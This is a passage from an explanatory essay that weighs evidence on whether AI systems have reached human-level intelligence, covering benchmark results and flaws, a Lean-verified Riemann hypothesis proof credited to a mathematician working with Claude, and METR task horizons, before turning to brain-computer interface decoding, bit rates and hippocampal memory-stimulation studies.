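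Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail any test that examiners keep renewing with material no machine saw in training. The March scores fit this prediction well, since the best models made almost no progress on a new kind of puzzle that people could solve. But six months later, a model solved nearly all of the unpublished games that the foundation uses for its official scores.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the format was public by then, so companies could have trained their models on similar games. That makes the September result less impressive, but people also bring experience from other video games, such as expecting a key press to move something. The result therefore counts against the prediction as they stated it, but less against their broader view that machines cannot cope when the rules themselves keep changing, because each game has fixed rules. A fairer test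 of that view would use a completely new format each time, and only models finished before anyone outside the examining team knew the format.

### Benchmarks with wrong answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, reserves Tier 4 for the hardest, which are comparable to research problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 problems in July 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

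Most adults would score zero on Tier 4, so the test measures expert ability in one subject, not human-level ability in general. Errors affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch released a corrected version of Tier 4 in June 2026. Astra took this version, which has 43 problems.

Programming tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software faults and checks their solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in its review *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). In November Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his AI newsletter, thezvi, that Epoch's reviews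 had found severe issues in several common benchmarks.

The two kinds of fault distort scores in opposite directions. Broken tests make models look worse than they are, since a program that fixed every bug correctly could still fail all 82 of those problems and score only 84 per cent. Memorised solutions make models look better than they are. Nobody can correct for both without examining the problems one by one, so a score of 80 per cent on such a benchmark is weak evidence of ability. Solving a new problem whose solution anyone can check is much stronger evidence.

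### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians estimate how many there are below *x* with the formula

li(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ d*t* / ln *t*

If the hypothesis is true, then for any *x* of at least 2,657 this estimate is wrong by less than

√*x* ln *x* / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate could be off by at most 1.1 million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. According to the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from well-understood exceptions at the negative even integers. Checking examples cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many.

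On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed over about six weeks with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no conventional paper.

A small program called a kernel checks a Lean proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The kernel might still have a bug, or the code might correctly prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

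Mathematicians had already largely dealt with the second danger. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

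To guard against bugs, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independently written checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

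Other mathematicians have since examined the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, although a further run of the complete proof through Lean's standard kernel was still in progress on 22 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Luke Sernau and collaborators then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version has also passed independent checks.

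There is now very little reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

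Alpöge chose the approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov settled a comparable question in an easier setting. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of operations called theta lifts, and he credits Claude with finding the right length for the series. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out.

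This is Alpöge's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. If it is accurate, Claude did original mathematics of the highest quality, but with direction from a specialist who knew which ideas were promising. A less expert user might have got nothing from the same model. Anthropic had given Claude the problem earlier, and reported in August that the model could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a partial result.

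Progress has been very fast. In June the best model solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a test that uses unpublished mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that it fell short of top mathematicians. In October OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings in mathematics, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, notes that some of the other papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

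Alpöge's proof can be roughly compared with human work released the same day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI when a colleague released his unfinished 900-page draft. Readers have since used AI to help find possible problems in the draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

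The Riemann proof arguably reaches the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary, but it does not show that Claude is as capable at everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that models might struggle to plan a wedding even if they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

One reason to take this possibility seriously is that mathematics has a reliable referee. Suppose a model has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a valid step on each independent attempt. If Lean rejects every bad attempt, the chance of finding a valid one within 500 tries is

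1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A wedding planner cannot book 500 venues and keep the best result, and physics also lacks a ready way to check many attempts and pick the best. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a proposed quantum theory of gravity that a physicist developed with Astra and posted five days after the Riemann proof. The theory remains unverified and contested, because logic alone cannot show that a theory describes nature.

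### Work that takes days or weeks

Jobs usually involve long stretches of work in which early mistakes affect later steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tries to measure how well models handle long tasks with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three and a half hours, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizon of the best models is now uncertain.

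A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can be trusted with two days' work. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple version, with *h* for the horizon and *t* for the time a person would need,

*P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

If *h* is 16 hours, the model would succeed about 99 per cent of the time at ten-minute tasks, 80 per cent at four-hour tasks and 9 per cent at tasks that take a month's work, or 160 hours. The real curve may be steeper or shallower. People fail at long projects too, so a fair comparison would need their success rate. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each has a definite measure of success.

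Reliability still seems to be a problem, judging by OpenAI's own figures. AGI Society lists Astra's scores on four tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The scores range from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop software. Astra did far better in mathematics, but we would need human scores on the same agent tasks to say how far below people it is.

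Some weaknesses are unrelated to length. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, asks models to write a scene from an obscure detective novel, given the events leading up to it. She finds it very hard to get good prose from them. Many people would fail this test too, but the models were trained on far more detective fiction than any person has read.

### Driving, robots and learning from few examples

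Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disagreed two days later, calling it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. He pointed out that there is still no "level 5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could, even though companies have billions of hours of driving data. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

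Driverless cars already carry paying passengers, as readers pointed out, but only in particular areas, so they do not meet LeCun's standard. Another reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 99,000 hours, still only about one ten-thousandth of a billion hours. The gap is too large to dismiss, although neither figure includes the evolution that prepared the teenager's brain for seeing and moving.

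LeCun's examples involve both physical skill and cognitive ability. A general definition of human-level intelligence covers cognitive tasks, so poor physical skill alone would not disqualify a machine. But driving also requires judging what a cyclist is about to do, and an eight-year-old clearing a table has to work out what will topple if she pulls it. Language models that do well in typed tests may lack these cognitive abilities.

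The other difficulty is that machines need so many examples to learn. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true of chess skill once acquired, but a new employee has to learn the firm's systems within weeks, so learning quickly is part of performing well. Elisa Freschi, another of the *Daily Nous* commenters, thinks the difference in data shows that infants recognise patterns while language models rely on quantity.

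Results on ARC-AGI-3 complicate her view. Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it saw the games, but it then usually worked out their rules in fewer actions than people did. So a trained model can learn some new things quickly. No one has yet shown that a model can learn a new physical skill this quickly, or keep what it has learned for months and build on it.

### The record under each definition

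By the conversational definition, AI has reached human level, at least in short conversations with ordinary interrogators. A harder test would have people who know the models' weaknesses question both models and real people for several days. If these interrogators still could not tell the models from the people, there would be little room to dispute that AI had reached human level by this definition.

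Breadth is harder to judge. Today's models clearly meet Agüera y Arcas's standard, as even early language models did. The stricter definition also requires them to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Current models exceed nearly everyone in mathematics but appear to fall short on long projects and on tasks that depend on physical understanding. In the public record, these abilities are also spread across several systems. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Astra holds the record on ARC-AGI-3, and other programs drive cars. To meet the stricter definition, a single system would have to do all of these things about as well as people can.

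Gary Marcus, a critic of claims that AGI has arrived, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks as a test of breadth, and suggested that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Some of the tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, are beyond nearly everyone, so a model could fail them and still be at human level. A fairer test would use a wide range of tasks that ordinary adults can do, including some never before used as benchmarks, and give the same tasks to a representative group of people.

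No system meets the economic definition on this evidence, because the best agents still fail a large share of the tasks in tests of office and computer work. Firms could supply the missing evidence by giving a model whole jobs for several months, without a person to correct it, and comparing its work with that of new employees. Jobs that involve manual work would also require capable robots.

AI systems also have not met Bach's condition that an intelligent system should learn from far less text than current models do. A developer could meet it by training a model on roughly as much language as a child hears, perhaps with video of what a child sees, and showing that the model reasons as well as a teenager.

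## How much information implants can read from the brain

Step four of the materialist argument is the claim that devices can join in the processes inside a living brain. The evidence for this claim comes from people with brain-computer interfaces, and the claim does not depend on how well AI systems perform. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong wrote in a May 2026 Bloomberg explainer that only hundreds of people have these interfaces. Most of the devices record from the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement.

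### From a spike to a command

When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes for about a millisecond. Engineers call this change a spike. An implant turns spikes into the movement of a cursor in five steps:

1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it thousands of times a second.
2. A chip registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold well outside the background noise.
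3. The system counts the spikes at each electrode over a short interval, which gives a list of firing rates.
4. A program called a decoder converts the list into a command, such as a direction and a speed.
5. The cursor moves, and the user watches it and adjusts.

According to the investment firm Social Capital, the chip in Neuralink's N1 implant detects spikes and sends them by Bluetooth to a phone or computer. The decoder first needs about 20 minutes of calibration, during which the user imagines particular movements and the software learns which firing patterns go with them.

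The simplest decoders are linear. If *r* is the list of firing rates, *r*₀ the rates at rest and *v* the cursor's velocity, then

*v* = *W*(*r* − *r*₀)

where *W* is a table of weights learned in calibration. Suppose the implant records only two neurons. Neuron A fires 10 times a second at rest, and each extra spike a second moves the cursor right at half a centimetre a second. Neuron B fires 20 times a second at rest, and each extra spike a second moves the cursor up at 0.4 centimetres a second. If A now fires 30 times a second and B fires 15 times, the cursor moves right at 10 centimetres a second and down at 2.

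Real decoders use far more neurons, because a single one is too noisy. A neuron that fires 20 times a second produces two spikes in a tenth of a second on average, but the count typically varies by about √2 spikes, or 70 per cent. A hundred such neurons produce 200 spikes, give or take 14, or 7 per cent. Halving that error would take 400 neurons. Adding electrodes that pick up the same information therefore brings diminishing returns, so electrodes that pick up new information help more.

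Speech decoders work in a similar way. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes Kenneth Shock, a participant in VOICE, Neuralink's speech trial. Shock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His implant records from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Software turns the signals into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then into words, which a computer speaks in a synthetic version of his own voice. He calibrated the system by speaking aloud, then mouthing words silently, and finally imagining speech without moving.

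Most speech decoders also use a language model to choose between similar words. Suppose the neural signals favour "pig" over "big" by 60 to 40, but "big" is 100 times as likely given the rest of the sentence. The odds on "big" are then 100 × 40/60, or about 67 to 1. The language model prevents many errors in ordinary sentences, but it makes errors more likely when the user means to say something unusual.

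### Where the electrodes go

Engineers can place sensors inside the brain, on its surface, in its blood vessels or outside the head. A sensor closer to the neurons generally gets a clearer signal but requires more dangerous surgery.

| Design | What it detects | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrating threads or needles | spikes from single neurons or small groups | opening the skull, bleeding, infection, scarring, electrodes that move |
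| Surface arrays | the combined activity of thousands of neurons | opening the skull, bleeding, infection |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | combined activity, blurred by distance and the vessel wall | blood clots, damage to the vessel |
| Ultrasound | changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more | no surgical risk if the device stays outside the skull, but bone distorts the sound |

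Blackrock Neurotech's penetrating Utah array has the longest record in people, about two decades. Swetlitz and colleagues count more than 55 patients with the company's implants. Precision Neuroscience says that more than 85 patients have received its surface array, which US regulators have cleared for use for less than 30 days. Synchron has tested its device in ten people. Surgeons insert it through the jugular vein and leave it in a blood vessel on top of the brain. Several newer companies are pursuing ultrasound. One of them, Merge Labs, has considered genetically altering brain cells to make their activity easier for a device outside the brain to detect.

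Swetlitz and colleagues warn that systems around the world are hard to compare because companies have published so little that independent scientists can analyse. Paradromics, which makes a penetrating implant, puts BrainGate (an American research consortium) and Neuralink at roughly 10 to 20 bits a second, and Synchron at one or two. Paradromics competes with Neuralink and Synchron, but one would expect a large gap given the difference in signal.

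### Scoring a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control by the achieved bit rate. The user selects one highlighted target after another on a grid of *N* targets. If they make *C* correct selections and *I* incorrect ones in *t* seconds, the rate is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *I*) / *t*

or zero if the mistakes outnumber the correct selections. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard. One key has to be "delete", which leaves *N* − 1 useful choices, and every mistake costs an extra selection to remove it.

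With 900 targets, each correct selection counts as log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits, and each mistake cancels one correct selection. A user who makes 66 correct selections and 6 mistakes in a minute therefore has 60 net correct selections, a rate of 9.8 bits a second. If the same user made only 60 selections in a minute and got 6 of them wrong, the net total would be 48 and the rate about 7.8 bits a second.

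Scores have risen since 2017, when three people in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, gives 9.51 for Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, in July 2024. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32, set by a participant it calls P15. Three participants beat the company's previous record of 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

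Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years, but its best score has since risen by 19 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working when he reached 9.51 bits per second, which suggests that the number of electrodes did not limit his score.

Neuralink says that able-bodied people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, a figure that Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) repeats. If this is right, the best implant users, who cannot move their hands, are now slightly faster than ordinary mouse users. But the comparison is Neuralink's own, and its participants are unusually well practised, averaging 50 hours of use a week according to Social Capital. A fair comparison would give able-bodied volunteers the same grid and as much practice.

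Writing can also be slow even when the bit rate on a grid is high. With 900 targets, 11.32 bits a second is about 69 net selections a minute, or about 12 words a minute if each selection were a letter. Larger keys would be quicker to hit, but each selection would carry fewer bits.

Other implants decode finger movements instead. In a BrainGate study published in 2026, two people with paralysis typed by attempting 30 different finger movements, each of which stood for a key on a virtual keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster one typed 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. The other managed up to 47 characters a minute, or about nine words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. (The two magazines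 disagree about which participant was which.)

### Attempted speech

Speech is the fastest way most people have of putting thoughts into words, at around 150 words a minute in conversation. Implants have not reached that speed, but they have become much more accurate. The main academic results are these, where the error rate is the share of words that the system got wrong:

| Team and year | Participant | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word errors |
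|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | woman with ALS | 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | woman paralysed by a stroke | 1,024 words | 78 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | man with ALS | 125,000 words | about 32 in conversation | 2.66% |

The San Francisco team used a surface array, so an implant does not need the spikes of single neurons to decode speech quickly.

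The fall in errors gives the user many more sentences without a mistake. If mistakes were independent, an eight-word sentence would be entirely correct about 10 per cent of the time at an error rate of 25 per cent, and 81 per cent of the time at 2.66 per cent. The Davis system used 256 electrodes and learned quickly. After half an hour of training data, it decoded a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6 per cent accuracy. On the second day, with another 1.4 hours of data, it got 90.2 per cent of words right from the full vocabulary.

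The same man then used his implant at home for nearly two years. Paradromics' *Proven Longevity and Decoding Accuracy With Connexus® BCI* summarises the report in *Nature Medicine* and gives a word accuracy of over 99 per cent with no researchers present. Good performance at home is stronger evidence that an implant is useful than a record from one laboratory session, although these results come from only one person.

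Neuralink claims a combination of speed and accuracy that none of the academic teams matched in those studies. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports the company's statement that one participant produced 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors in their first week. This is an early result from one user, and it is only loosely comparable with the Davis figure, because people talk more slowly when they have to think of what to say than when they read sentences from a screen.

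### What 50,000 hours of recordings added

Decoders need repeated recalibration because the signals drift. Electrodes shift slightly and the state of the user's body changes, so a decoder that worked well may work poorly a few days later. Neuralink's participants had been spending about 55 minutes a week on recalibration.

By October 2026, people with Neuralink implants had used them for more than 50,000 hours, and the company trained what it calls a foundation model on the recordings. Most of the data had no labels showing what the user was trying to do. Neuralink therefore trained programs called encoders to find recurring patterns in the signals and turn a noisy, drifting input into a steadier one that an ordinary decoder can learn from.

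Chip.pl reports that some users now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a user could still use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier. These figures all come from Neuralink's own technical account.

According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company tailored its encoders to each person, using that person's own recordings. The 50,000 hours of brain activity have therefore not produced a single decoder that can read anyone. The first participant alone supplied more than 9,000 hours. Neuralink also moved a model from participant P9 to participant P2, leaving 99 per cent of it unchanged, and it outperformed P2's existing decoder. But models trained on many people's combined data have not yet improved live performance.

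Academic teams have had more success with pooled data. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model that was trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans and improved decoding on eight tasks. For speech, Zhang et al., in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, cut the word error rate from 24.69 to 10.22 per cent for systems that decode brain signals directly into sentences. Their benchmarks use stored recordings, where decoding is easier to improve than in live control, because a live user reacts to the decoder's mistakes and so changes the signals it has to interpret.

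### If behaviour runs at ten bits a second

A faster implant may not let healthy users send much more information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in the journal *Neuron* in 2025 that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second. They found rates of the same order of magnitude in tasks as different as typing, movement, perception and memory.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. In typing, the choice of key counts, but how hard it is pressed does not, because only the choice changes the text. Typing 100 words a minute comes to about 10 bits a second, by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

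A movement can be intricate and still carry little information in this sense. Someone solving a Rubik's cube coordinates dozens of muscles precisely, but decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Habits, reflexes and the cube's mechanism determine the rest of the movement. Jiang infers that an implant can help people carry out decisions faster and more reliably, but that further gains depend increasingly on how fast people form new decisions. On this view, a healthy user of an implant that could carry 1,000 bits a second would leave 99 per cent of its capacity unused.

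Hardware with spare capacity may already exist. Paradromics says its implant transmitted more than 200 bits a second from the brain of a sheep. The company played sequences of tones, with five tones standing for each letter, and decoded what the sheep had heard. Because the experimenters chose the tones, the test measures how much the device can record, not how much a sheep or a person could deliberately express.

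Zheng and Meister's data come from people using ordinary bodies, so if hands and mouths are the bottleneck, the rate of behaviour is little evidence of the rate of thought. Jiang accepts that an inner stream of plans or meanings could be faster, and that how much faster is an open empirical question. He doubts that it could be faster by orders of magnitude, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammals' brains differ in volume several thousandfold, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all of them. This similarity is suggestive at best, because a rhythm's frequency does not determine how much information the brain handles in each cycle.

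Another reply is that the figure depends on what counts as part of the task. If a violinist's exact pressure on the bow matters, that pressure carries information, and a link that conveyed it would be worth having. This is a fair point about music, drawing and surgery, but it gives less support to Musk's hope of keeping pace with AI, which requires people to produce ideas faster.

A slow link can also achieve more if the machine at the other end does more of the work. In a 72-hour session at a VOICE participant's home, engineers connected his implant to Grok, an AI agent. He could think the words "Hey, Neuralink", state a task and leave Grok to carry it out on his computer. These features are prototypes tested with one person, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). An instruction of 40 characters contains about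 40 bits, but it might save him ten minutes of clicking. This could be a great gain for a man who can neither move nor speak, though a healthy person can give the same instruction aloud.

A decoder could also predict what the user is about to write and offer eight complete sentences. Choosing one of the eight conveys three bits, so if reading and choosing take three seconds, the user conveys one bit a second, however good the electrodes are. The user can still save time if the sentence is long. But the implant cannot safely skip the choice, because a word can be active in the brain without the user wanting to say it. Jiang notes that a speech decoder may pick up words that the user is reading silently or suppressing.

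Neuralink's "teleporting" cursor could help show what limits users' speed, because it jumps straight to the target the user has in mind and so removes the time spent moving. If its well-practised users levelled off near the speed of well-practised mouse users, most of the delay would come from seeing the target and settling on it. If they kept getting faster as decoders improved, the body would have been the bottleneck. A record of 11.32 is too close to the ordinary range of 8 to 10 to show which explanation is right.

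The estimate matters much less for patients, because someone who communicates at one or two bits a second can gain a lot before reaching ten.

### Why a thought is harder to read than a movement

The implants with the best results decode intended movements, including the movements of speech. Some advocates of augmentation hope that implants will help with half-formed ideas, but a device that did this would have to read something other than intended movements.

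Ignacio Saez, who directs a human neurophysiology laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, and his colleagues describe the difficulty of decoding thought in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The article is a review and a plan for future devices. Infobae's *Cuál es la próxima frontera en las interfaces cerebro-computadora* (2026) quotes Saez as saying that decoding thought is fundamentally different from decoding movement. The brain represents movement in a compact, stable and well-mapped region, whereas attention, memory and emotion involve networks that are spread across the brain and can reorganise within seconds. The same pattern of activity can also mean completely different things in different contexts.

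The cortex has an area of roughly 2,000 square centimetres, so a one-square-centimetre implant covers about a two-thousandth of it. That is enough to read the signals that control the hand, because the neurons involved lie close together. To read a memory that involves many distant regions, surgeons would need to put implants in many places, and each would add risk. If the meaning of a pattern depends on context, the decoder also needs information about the context, and may need separate calibration for each one.

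Implants are harder to calibrate for reading half-formed ideas than for reading imagined movements. For movements, an engineer can ask a user to imagine moving a hand to the left, and then knows what the recorded activity means. This doesn't work for half-formed ideas, because the engineer can't request a particular one and the user may not be able to say afterwards what it was. Encoders like Neuralink's can find recurring patterns without labels, but someone still has to discover what the patterns stand for.

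The line between movement and thought is blurry, however. Swetlitz and colleagues describe recent systems that decode inner speech, the words people say to themselves without trying to move. Jiang cites work that reconstructs some of the meaning of language people have heard or imagined. *Moving intentions from brains to machines* (2026) proposes going further by designing interfaces around the result a person intends. It draws on ideomotor theory, which holds that people begin a voluntary action by representing the sensation it will produce. Such a device might recognise that a woman wants the light on without decoding how she would reach for the switch, but only after she had formed that intention.

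## Whether implants can improve memory, perception or thought

A device that only reads brain activity can help someone act on a decision, but to improve memory or perception directly, it would also have to send signals into the brain. Most of the evidence on memory comes from people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons place electrodes in their brains for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take memory tests while they are in hospital. Because epilepsy often affects memory, their results are only indirect evidence about healthy people.

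### Why writing is harder than reading

A recording electrode picks up signals from many cells, and software can sort out the useful ones afterwards. Nothing can sort a pulse of current once it has left the electrode. By a common rule of thumb, a pulse of *I* microamps directly excites neurons out to a distance in millimetres of about

*r* = √(*I*/*k*)

where *k* is about 1,300, although measured values vary widely. At 150 microamps, the current in one of the memory experiments, *r* is about a third of a millimetre. A sphere of that radius in the human cortex contains several thousand neurons. The pulse can make many of them fire together, whatever each was doing before, and it also excites axons that happen to pass by, which carry the effect to distant parts of the brain. *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation* (2025), a study of 23 patients, describes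 scientists' understanding of how such currents affect single cells as limited.

The second difficulty is supplying new content, because, as Bostrom argued, brains share no common code. Engineers can record a person's pattern for something they have already seen, but a person has no pattern to record for something they have never learned.

Scar tissue also forms around electrodes and separates them from the neurons, so the device may need more current to reach the same cells. More current spreads further, and too much can damage tissue or cause a seizure. The memory experiments provide little evidence about this problem because their electrodes stay in only briefly.

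### Patterns from the patient's own hippocampus

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, dealt with the content problem by using each patient's own activity. They worked in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, and in particular on the signals that one part of it, CA3, sends to another, CA1:

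1. The patient looked at an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others.
2. Electrodes recorded neurons in CA3 and CA1 during this task.
3. A mathematical model learned how CA1 responded to CA3 when the patient answered correctly.
4. In a later session, the model used live activity in CA3 to predict what CA1 should do, and the electrodes stimulated CA1 in that pattern while the patient looked at a new image.

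The device reinforces a response that the model predicts the hippocampus will make. It does not supply any information of its own, although people often describe this as replaying a memory.

Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that, with the stimulation, eight patients scored 37 per cent above baseline on the short task and 35 per cent above it when recognising images up to 75 minutes later. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60 to 81 correct answers out of 100 would count as 35 per cent. Random stimulation, used as a control, left performance the same or made it worse.

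Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, studied 25 people from the same pool of patients and gave the scores themselves. The control conditions were trials without stimulation and trials with a random pattern or one meant for a different kind of image:

| Memory before surgery | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or mismatched pattern |
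|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (12 patients) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal (12 patients) | 76.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The relative gain was 22 per cent for patients with impaired memory and 9 per cent for those with normal memory. The 9 per cent gain is the closest these studies come to evidence of augmentation. The wrong patterns did not help, so the gain seems to depend on the pattern and not just on the current.

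However, these figures have a serious problem because they leave out the one category of images where the method failed. Many of the patients received a second version of the method, which used one fixed pattern for each category of image. With this version, stimulation consistently reduced memory for pictures of buildings. Roeder and colleagues decided that this category was badly designed and left those trials out. They may have had good reason to doubt the category, but excluding it makes the method look better.

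*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the fixed patterns, kept the buildings in its analysis. It covered 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 study. Three patients did significantly better overall with stimulation than in their own trials without it, and four did significantly worse. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, 9 improved significantly and 5 got significantly worse. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three of the 67 would look significant by chance.

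Each patient in the 2024 experiment also had only six or seven matching trials per category. This gave a statistical power of about 10 per cent, so the test would miss a typical real effect about nine times in ten. All but one of the improvements in a category came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four patients with intact memory who received it on both sides improved in any category. The division between normal and impaired memory is also uncertain, because one patient counts as normal in the 2022 paper and mildly impaired in the 2024 one.

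### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018), 25 patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then tried to recall the words aloud. A program learned from at least three sessions without stimulation which brain activity predicted that a patient would later remember a word. In later sessions it estimated the chance of recall as each word appeared. If the estimate was below 50 per cent, the electrodes delivered half a second of current, which was not meant to reproduce any pattern of brain activity.

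The experiment had two controls. On some lists the program made its estimates but never stimulated the brain, so the team could compare stimulated and unstimulated words that the program had rated equally likely to be forgotten. The team also compared 18 stimulation sites on the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, with 11 sites elsewhere.

Patients in the first group had recalled 26.1 per cent of the words in the earlier sessions. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex made them 15 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to recall a word. If that applied to every word on a list, they would recall 3.6 words on average instead of 3.1. Stimulation at the other sites produced no gain. Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that they forgot, the program rated the remembered word higher only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.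 A more accurate program might therefore produce larger gains.

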